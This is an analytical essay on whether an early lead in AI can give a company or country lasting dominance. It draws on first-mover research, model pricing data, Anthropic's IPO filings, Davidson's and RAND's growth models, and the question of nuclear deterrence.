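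*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists four advantages that followers have: they can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, they enter after much of the uncertainty about technology and customers has been resolved, a change in technology can give them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. DeepSeek's reasoning model is a clear case of free-riding. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) adds that pioneers may acquire the wrong resources, because nobody knows which ones the market will reward. An AI company that signs ten years of data-centre contracts takes the same risk.

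### What happened to earlier pioneers

Until the 1990s, most research suggested that pioneers did very well, holding about 30 percent of their markets on average. But much of this research relied on surveys of companies that still existed, which left out pioneers that had failed. Successful latecomers could also forget that anyone had come before them and call themselves pioneers, as 52 percent of the companies in the main database did.

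Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, went back to articles and books published when each market was new. They studied 50 product categories, from soap to personal computers, and calculated success rates for the 36 in which they could identify the first company to sell the product. They found that:

- 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand had ended
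- pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent, counting the failures as zero
- 11 percent of pioneers still led their markets.

The "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly, did much better. Only 8 percent had failed, 53 percent still led, and their average share was 28 percent. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Xerox entered the office copier market nine years after 3M, though many people think Xerox invented it. Remington Rand made the first sale of a mainframe computer in 1951, and IBM followed in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

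Golder and Tellis did not choose their 36 categories at random, but their selection probably favoured pioneers. They drew 12 categories from a list of brands with famously long leads and chose seven more because they had well-known pioneers. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47 percent failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when they are sold at a profit. Golder and Tellis measured market share and concede that a failed pioneer may have made good money. Their comparison also favours the early leaders, which by definition were already ahead. A fairer test would compare pioneers with all later entrants, including the many that never led a market. An earlier study they cite, of Iowa newspapers, compared first and second entrants and found that they survived equally long.

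*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study of 36 categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where buyers cared more about quality than variety. Both conditions seem to hold for AI, at least in demanding work such as programming.

This history is good evidence against assuming that the first seller wins, though it doesn't show that arriving late is itself an advantage. Golder and Tellis think early leaders succeeded because they saw the opportunity and committed large resources to it. That could also describe the richest AI developers, whether or not they were first.

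### Old abilities get cheap while the frontier gets dearer

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an August analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared open-weight models with two leading closed ones on a set of tests for agents. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less to use, according to a manager's estimate in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Together, these figures suggest the price of a given level of ability falls by more than half in about six months. The estimate is rough because a model that matches another on tests may need more tokens or attempts to do the same job.

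At the frontier, by contrast, the same article reports that American companies' prices per token kept rising. They can charge more because the newest models do work that older ones couldn't do at any price. But frontier developers also face pressure to cut prices. In late October, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI had halved the price of a new model, in a headline that accompanies 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article on Anthropic's finances.

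Many customers have already moved to the cheaper models. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, sent an average of 11 percent of its traffic to Chinese models in 2025. That share was over 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026 until The Decoder published its article. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten built what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek's V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

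In one week of August, OpenRouter's users ran 34.25 trillion tokens on Chinese models and 9.17 trillion on American ones, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese models therefore had 79 percent of the two countries' combined tokens. But if those tokens cost 60 to 90 percent less than American ones, Chinese models earned only 27 to 60 percent of the combined revenue. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, because it attracts people who want to switch models. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes about as many tokens in a day as OpenRouter's users ran on both countries' models in that week.

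### Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's challenge

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which opened a frontier developer's accounts to outsiders for the first time. The annual and half-year figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the second- and third-quarter figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus those for the second quarter. American rules require annual accounts to be audited but not interim ones, so the 2026 figures should count as unaudited.

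| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | −$0.55 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| First quarter 2026 (unaudited) | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 (unaudited) | $11.56 billion | $0.97 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 (unaudited) | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

About $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had become more valuable, so headlines about the loss are misleading here. The third-quarter operating loss isn't good evidence of a price war either, because it included about $2 billion for a donation-matching programme, according to 吕. But quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent.

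Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames part of the slowdown on model quality. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. OpenAI is private and publishes no comparable accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much business moved between the two companies. Astra also came out only in September, the last month of the quarter. If Mowshowitz is right, though, a few disappointing models can weaken a leader's position within months, and its existing customers protect it only partly.

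OpenAI has had the same problem. Cloutier and colleagues recount that OpenAI and Google traded first place on reasoning tests in 2025, while Anthropic made Claude the default tool for programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests of agents, but people preferred to work with Claude because Anthropic had built better software around it. This looks much like the old pattern, in which the company that opens a market is not always the one that profits most from it.

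Anthropic's customers pay mainly for what they use, so they could leave quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company warns large customers may cut their spending. But Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This shows that they want much more AI, but not that they would stay if a rival offered the same thing for less.

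Some signs point to a stronger hold on customers. Over half of Anthropic's larger customers now use both its raw models and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. Werdmuller (2026) argues in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that models offer almost no protection from competitors, because a programmer can replace one with another and keep the same prompts. He thinks the protection comes from contracts, connections to a company's other systems, and convenient features. SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the firm's tests.

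### How much a model earns before a substitute arrives

A rough example can show how much the length of a lead is worth. Suppose a frontier model brings in $5 billion a month, slightly less than Anthropic's average in the third quarter, and costs $2 billion a month to run for customers. Anthropic's whole computing bill, including research, was 58 percent of its revenue that quarter, so 40 percent for serving customers is plausible. The developer then has $3 billion a month left for research, staff and everything else.

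After T months, a rival offers an adequate substitute at a much lower price. Half the customers leave, and the developer has to halve its price to keep the others. Revenue falls to $1.25 billion a month and serving costs to $1 billion, which leaves $0.25 billion. If customers use the model for 18 months in all, it earns

E = 3T + 0.25(18 − T)

billion dollars before the cost of developing it. A substitute after four months limits this to $15.5 billion. After 12 months, the figure is $37.5 billion.

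Switching costs can protect much of the developer's income after a substitute arrives. If only a fifth of the customers leave and the rest pay a fifth less, the developer keeps $1.6 billion a month.

| What happens when the substitute arrives | Earnings if it takes 4 months | Earnings if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half leave, the rest pay half | $15.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| A fifth leave, the rest pay a fifth less | $34.4 billion | $45.6 billion |

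A four-month lead with loyal customers earns almost as much as a 12-month lead with disloyal ones. A developer might therefore gain almost as much from better software and contracts as from eight more months without competition.

The example assumes full sales from the first day and no growth in demand. Customers take time to adopt a model, which would make a four-month lead worth less, but growing demand could offset some of the price cuts.

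### Commodities, or a chain of short leads

If these figures are roughly right, models become commodities (products that buyers choose mainly on price) within months, and a developer that relied on one model would soon be in trouble. But the leader can release a better model before a substitute for the old one appears. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average after late 2025.

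In the worked example, a developer that released a sufficiently better model every four months would keep earning $3 billion a month, or $36 billion a year. It would develop three models a year, so it would break even if each cost $12 billion. A rival with half as many customers would break even at $6 billion per model. The larger company could therefore spend twice as much on each model, which might keep it ahead and bring in still more customers. This is the strongest argument that a series of short leads could produce lasting dominance.

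The weakness of this argument is that rivals don't have to fund their work from AI sales. Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses, and investors will lend to a challenger if they think it can win. Followers also spend less to reach the same level of capability. The leader's larger budget would keep it ahead only if the extra money produced improvements that customers noticed, and American labs' far greater resources have so far given them a lead of only months over China.

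Staying in front is also becoming much more expensive. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it reached the frontier using very little of its investors' money. It has since disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

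The company can afford this for now. Its share sale in November and a private placement raised over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The opening share price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports a closing price of just over $97, which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. Few companies could raise this much money, which protects Anthropic from small competitors but much less from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

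The contracts also don't give Anthropic control of the chip supply. Nvidia, AMD, Google and the chipmaker TSMC all invested in the private placement, but they also supply Anthropic's rivals. According to 吕, about $214 billion of the commitments can still lapse, for example if a partner fails to get financing. If demand is lower than expected, the rest could become the wrong resources that Lieberman and Montgomery warned about, with years of payments still due.

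Anthropic doesn't appear to think its position is safe. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Prospectuses list a wide range of risks to protect companies from lawsuits, so this isn't a forecast, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Individual models lose much of their value within months, while a few rich companies keep most of the paying customers for the most advanced models, and the lead changes among them. Those companies could all become extremely profitable, or competition could pass most of the benefit to customers. Lasting dominance by one company looks unlikely under current conditions.

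### If AI could replace most labour

An AI that could do most jobs would have a much larger market, since employers would pay for it from their wage budgets instead of their software budgets. But a larger market doesn't by itself help the first seller keep it. Suppose an AI can do a $60,000 job with $5,000 worth of computing. A single seller could charge close to $60,000. Two sellers with equally good AIs and plenty of chips would undercut each other until the price was close to $5,000, and employers would keep most of the difference.

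If employers wanted ten million AI workers but the world had only enough chips to run one million, their price would stay high even with a dozen equally good models on sale. The profits would go to whoever owned the chips or had rented them cheaply in advance. Anthropic's chip contracts might then be worth more than any lead in its models, though OpenAI or Google would benefit just as much from theirs.

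For one developer to dominate through its technology, rivals' models would have to remain inadequate for years. In long tasks, a small difference in reliability could make them inadequate. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes about 90 percent of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 37 percent. Employers might pay a very large premium for the better model. That advantage would end when a rival made the same improvement, so lasting dominance would require a technical lead of several years.

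Many jobs also need to be done only to a certain standard. Once a cheap model keeps accounts without errors, a more intelligent one is worth little extra to a bookkeeping firm. But in research, litigation and financial trading, being better than the competition is always valuable. The leading developer might hold on to those markets while selling AI labour for more routine jobs at close to cost.

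The leading developer might also stop selling its best AI and use it to compete with its former customers. For example, a company with the only AI able to design new drugs could earn more from the drugs than from renting out the AI. Patents on them would last about 20 years, long after rivals had matched the model. This is probably the most plausible way for a short technical lead to produce a lasting commercial one. But the company would still need laboratories, clinical trials and factories, and it would have to do the same in many industries to dominate the economy.

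## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

If AI made the leading country's whole economy grow faster than everyone else's for long enough, its rivals would become too small to compete. The leader wouldn't have to attack anyone or break any international norms. Unlike a company, which would have to win industry after industry to dominate an economy, a country already contains all of its industries. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

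### Growth that speeds up with size

Under ordinary growth, a large country doesn't increase its relative lead just by being large. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 3 percent a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would keep getting faster. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. To illustrate the idea, he uses a hyperbolic equation for a country's output Y after t years:

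Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the leader starts with an output of $30 trillion, its rival starts with $20 trillion, and k is 0.001 per trillion dollars per year, the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year and the rival at 2 percent.

| Years | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
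|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 trillion | $20 trillion | 1.5 |
| 20 | $75 trillion | $33 trillion | 2.25 |
| 30 | $300 trillion | $50 trillion | 6 |
| 33 | $3,000 trillion | $59 trillion | 51 |

A few months later, the equation makes the leader's output infinite, so it must stop describing any real economy before then. The economic gap grows explosively even though the rival is always 16.7 years behind. The same happens to the capability gap in a software explosion.

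Growth would have to become very fast for a country's initial lead to matter. In Davidson's example, an economy that is 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, AI labour and physical infrastructure might double in weeks.

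### Trade and the need for half of world output

The equation treats each country as growing on its own, without trade. Davidson concludes that, with trade, the largest trading bloc would grow fastest, even if the largest country was outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone had the same AI and the United States cut itself off, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States couldn't easily bargain its way to a larger share either, because without a deal it would shrink to a negligible part of the world economy. A country or bloc that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore first need more than half of world output.

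Davidson thinks an AI lead could let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or 73 percent of world output. The same rise would give China two thirds. The analogy is weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter of world output to almost three quarters, because Britain only went from 1 percent to 8 percent and took 400 years to do it.

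An alliance would start much closer to half of world output than the United States alone. Davidson's rounded figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for the United Kingdom, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, which add up to 50.5 percent. Without Australia, the bloc would fall below half unless AI had already raised its share.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world economy would be expensive. If the United States cut off trade, it would lose access to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It could also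 withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate trade on terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

This assumes the break hurts both sides equally. A leader whose growth depended on AI might suffer more from losing its chip suppliers than those suppliers would from losing American software, especially if another country's AI was only months behind. The suppliers could wait or demand a large share of the gains.

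### The sales a leader would have to forbid

Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to other countries, the most convincing objection to his argument. AI developers learn from each other, and followers could also copy physical products. A government might be able to keep a model's weights secret, but it could hardly stop foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart.

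The leading country's companies would also want to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and American AI would be worth much more combined with them. Davidson expects German workers to build robots in German factories with instructions from American AI systems, and those robots to then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German companies might even keep most of the profit.

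Each of these deals would make the United States richer but reduce its share of world output, because the buyer's country would also learn something. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many such sales, or charge foreigners for the knowledge as well as the product. American companies might be able to limit this loss by buying the foreign factories or by instructing their AIs not to help anyone copy their products. But a foreign government could still tax or seize a factory on its soil.

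Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States and used obedient AI to run the government and economy might also be able to do it. He is least sure about how strong diffusion will be after AGI.

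His two main conditions are hard to meet together. The alliance that produces half of world output includes 32 countries. All of them would need the technology, and any of them could leak it. A single government could keep secrets more easily, but no country produces half of world output by itself.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and AI might help its members make binding promises. A single country wouldn't have this problem, since its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

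### Resources in space

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead. Its growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

If a country with 90 percent of world output claims 90 percent of the solar system's energy, its rivals will have only the remaining tenth, even after they match its technology. The country will have made a temporary economic lead permanent without claiming a larger share of energy than its share of world output.

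It is much less clear whether a country could use space to gain dominance it didn't already have. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, particularly if others understood what was at stake and expanded too. It would gain more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. Either way, the country would have to build a large industry in space before it lost its lead on Earth.

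### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up.

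Davidson estimates the world's capital at $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of equipment, slightly more than all the spending commitments Anthropic has disclosed, and has nine months to multiply it. If the equipment can build copies of itself every month, the company ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later moved the start of the nine months to the end of a software explosion, when the AI would be much better at designing robots. That makes monthly doubling more believable, though it still requires industrial technology that nobody has.

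A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But its government would have strong reason to intervene as the company acquired the industrial base of a military power.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's argument depends on total output. RAND's 2026 report on decisive economic advantage, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, instead models the gap in income per person between a leading bloc and a following one. The two blocs start equal, the leader then gets a boost, and the model calculates whether the leader's advantage fades or grows over 20 years.

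It tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their technology is (x), how widely they use AI (z), and how much hardware they have to run AI on (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the other bloc's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about 100 times as much.

The technology gap changes each year by

x′ = φ + λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

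φ is the leader's initial push. λ_x measures what the gap does if left alone. If it is negative, followers copy faster than the leader moves ahead, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. If it is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology further, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, which depends on whichever is smaller, the deployment gap or the hardware gap, because a bloc learns only from systems it can actually run.

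The deployment gap changes by

z′ = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(0, z − h)

ξ is again an initial push, and λ_z is the rate at which the gap fades. ρ measures how much better technology encourages people to use more AI. The last term slows deployment down when the leader lacks the hardware for it, and τ sets how strongly.

The hardware gap changes by

h′ = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

ψ and λ_h play the same parts for hardware, and μ measures how much of its extra income the leader puts into chips and data centres. The income gap y depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital. If investors move quickly, y is simply x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. If they move slowly, income takes longer to respond.

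### When a small lead keeps growing

Once the initial push has faded, the gaps always grow if λ_x is positive. If λ_x is negative, the leader can still extend its lead through one of two loops.

When there is plenty of hardware, the leader learns from using AI and uses more AI as it gets better. RAND calls this the development flywheel. The lead grows if

βρ > λ_x·λ_z

which means that learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than copying and saturation wear the lead away.

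When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of it, learn from running more AI, and earn still more. RAND calls the result a hardware moat. With quick investment, the lead grows if

βμ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ)

Two of RAND's illustrative sets of values show how this second condition works. In the "stable gap" set, leads fade at a moderate rate and the leader learns little from deployment. In the "development flywheel" set, leads fade faster, but the leader learns far more.

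| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use, β | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reinvestment in hardware, μ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Fading of technology and hardware gaps, λ_x and λ_h | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| βμ | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| λ_x·(λ_h + μ) | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Result when hardware is scarce | The gap closes | The gap grows |

The gap can take a very long time to close. With the stable-gap values, the equations imply that the slowest-shrinking part of the lead has a half-life of about 32 years, so the follower could be behind for a generation even though the two countries are converging. With the flywheel values, the gap widens, and its logarithm eventually doubles every four and a half years. At that rate, a leader twice as rich as the follower would be four times as rich after four and a half years and 16 times as rich after nine.

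The gap is also stable only because hardware is scarce. With plenty of hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λ_x·λ_z (0.0225), so the lead would grow until the leader ran short of chips. A shortage can therefore keep a follower from falling further behind, as long as the leader can't quickly buy more chips.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with either quick or slow investment. A head start here means the period in which the leader receives its full initial push, not the lead time. RAND singled out runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If a leader that rich invested a tenth of its income in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware every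 year.

With quick investment, the outcomes were as follows.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

Slow investment made extreme gaps less common. With a six-month head start, 44.8 percent of runs reached a 100-fold gap.

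Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, 96 percent had a positive λ_x. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat, and only two through the development flywheel alone, because a leader that keeps deploying more AI usually runs out of hardware first.

To become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, reported a similar difference in an earlier model. By 2045, economies where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce were growing at least 25 points faster than economies that used AI only as a tool. But this compares two ways of developing AI, and doesn't show whether one country could keep the faster way to itself.

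### Why so many runs diverge

These shares depend partly on the range RAND chose for λ_x, so 53 percent isn't the probability of economic dominance. RAND drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were positive, and all of those runs were bound to diverge. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive. The even draw reflects uncertainty about λ_x and isn't evidence that a positive value is more likely than a negative one.

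The results look very different without those runs. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λ_x, which means followers copy technology faster than the leader can build on it. Judging by the totals, the gap closed in slightly more than half of these, and only 82, or about one in 18, reached extreme dominance, a 100-fold gap, even with RAND's generous ranges for the other feedbacks.

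The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. RAND derived it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software:

λ_x ≈ θ · s · (m − 1) · 1.4

Software currently improves by about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms. RAND assumed that automated research would make it improve four times as fast (m = 4), that half of software progress matters for the economy (s = 0.5), and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up never reaches the follower (θ = 0.25). These values give 0.53, which RAND rounded down.

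The assumed value of θ, under which a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader, largely determines the answer. Yet whether a leader's advances spread is the main point in dispute. If only 5 percent stayed with the leader, λ_x would be about 0.1. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, although its nearest rivals might do so months later.

The formula also doesn't match the model. It has the leader pulling ahead at a constant speed, while the model multiplies λ_x by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that, the leader in the model pulls away faster and faster, without limit, for as long as the run lasts. RAND acknowledges that if followers caught up more quickly when they were further behind, as they might with more to copy, the gap could end up very large but finite.

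The label "decisive economic advantage" also covers some modest leads. In runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. American output today is 1.25 times China's on Davidson's figures, a lead that nobody would call decisive. The gap in those runs would keep growing if nothing changed, though much could change over 20 years.

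The length of the head start has almost no effect on whether a gap grows. In the table, the share of runs that converge stays at about 20 percent whether the head start is three months or two years. This follows from the equations, in which the conditions for divergence don't depend on the size of the lead. Any lead grows if the feedback is strong enough and fades if it is too weak. A longer head start only makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years.

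The model does little to justify racing. If leads fade, a country that took more risks to gain an extra year's lead would lose it. If leads grow, the extra year would help, but the country might have pulled away with a much smaller lead. The extra year matters most when two countries are so close that racing decides which of them is ahead. Even then, the country with the best model may not have the lead that matters, according to a RAND newsletter post, which argues that China could gain an advantage through large-scale deployment and infrastructure without having the best models.

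### What a follower could do about it

RAND also tested how a follower might respond once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger response, "full-stack denial", combines restrictions on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its supply chains and construction. Its most forceful version averted a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules, averted the gap in 19 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology and less than 1 percent of those with it.

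RAND attributes the failure to the fact that these measures mostly slow deployment and hardware, while in an explosion the gap grows because technology improves itself. But the 12 percent also depends on how strong RAND assumed the policy to be. The strongest denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, so it can turn a positive value negative only if that value was below 0.06, which is 12 percent of the positive range. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the policy also works through other parameters and some runs miss the 20-year deadline. Still, a follower that could do more damage to the leader's research would presumably avert more cases.

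Earlier action works better in the model. Strong denial averted about a quarter of the explosion cases when the follower began it soon after the gap appeared. But a follower may not be able to impose strong denial. Today it is the leader, the United States, that can withhold advanced chips from China.

### Time and missing rivals

Other models give less dramatic results. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulated the American and Chinese economies and found the United States ahead, with China catching up. The American lead was steady while AI mainly assisted people. When AI worked independently, growth depended more on the number and quality of each country's AI agents, and China was quickly increasing both. This result conflicts with RAND's less than it seems to, because each depends on what the modellers assumed about the follower's progress. Neither model measures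 how fast followers would learn once AI did most of the research.

RAND's model also leaves out allies, failures to control AI, and trade in goods and services, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Trade could spread the gains to the follower, and an alliance could give it more hardware. If some work still needed people, more AI would add less to output until it had taken over most of the economy. That would probably delay a large gap between the leader and the follower, but RAND found that it wouldn't necessarily prevent one.

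Even when the leader pulls away, it takes years. In model runs with self-reinforcing technology, the leader took a median of about ten years to reach a 100-fold gap, and about three years in the fastest run, according to the RAND newsletter post. Without self-reinforcing technology, the median was 14.5 years. A follower seven months behind in AI today would have those years to copy the leader, find allies or use force. Neither Davidson nor RAND models the use of force.

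## Whether a lead could defeat nuclear-armed rivals

A country 100 times as rich as its rival would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power to make it give way on anything it cares about. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

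In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It must undermine a nuclear power's credible threat to retaliate, and it must improve military strength so abruptly that other states can't keep up.

A leader could meet the first condition by destroying or blocking the rival's weapons, or by making their use irrational. A rival with three missiles left, facing thousands, might surrender instead of firing them, because firing would lead to its own destruction. But if the rival fired anyway, the leader could lose up to three cities.

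### What defeating a second strike takes

A state's second-strike capability is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, gives three ways to defeat it. The attacker can destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the command networks used to order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles the rival fires back. The attacker can also combine these methods, so a good missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike.

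The attacker has very little room for error. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten. Even at 99 percent each, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Experts disagree about how much retaliation a leader would accept, which is a political judgement that better AI won't settle. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would be nearly pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

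### Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was enough to decide the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

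He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. He expects the leader to locate submarines and mobile missiles, sabotage weapons with tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

The argument depends heavily on the length of the lead. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at today's pace, but a seven-month lead would equal less than six years. For a seven-month lead to match even the low end of the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as it does now.

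The coalition also fought with weapons it had already built and trained with, whereas a superintelligence would start with only designs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so although the war is good evidence about tank battles, it doesn't show whether the side with a technological lead could escape nuclear retaliation.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to steel hulls, and radar satellites that pick up wakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests adding laser-equipped satellites and underwater drones. He says the lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The drones would then follow each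 submarine.

The attacker would still have to launch the satellites, build the drones, spread them over tens of millions of square kilometres and keep replacing them. Today's underwater drones can't operate for long, and they can't communicate over long distances without revealing their position. Some drones would have to operate in waters that the rival patrols.

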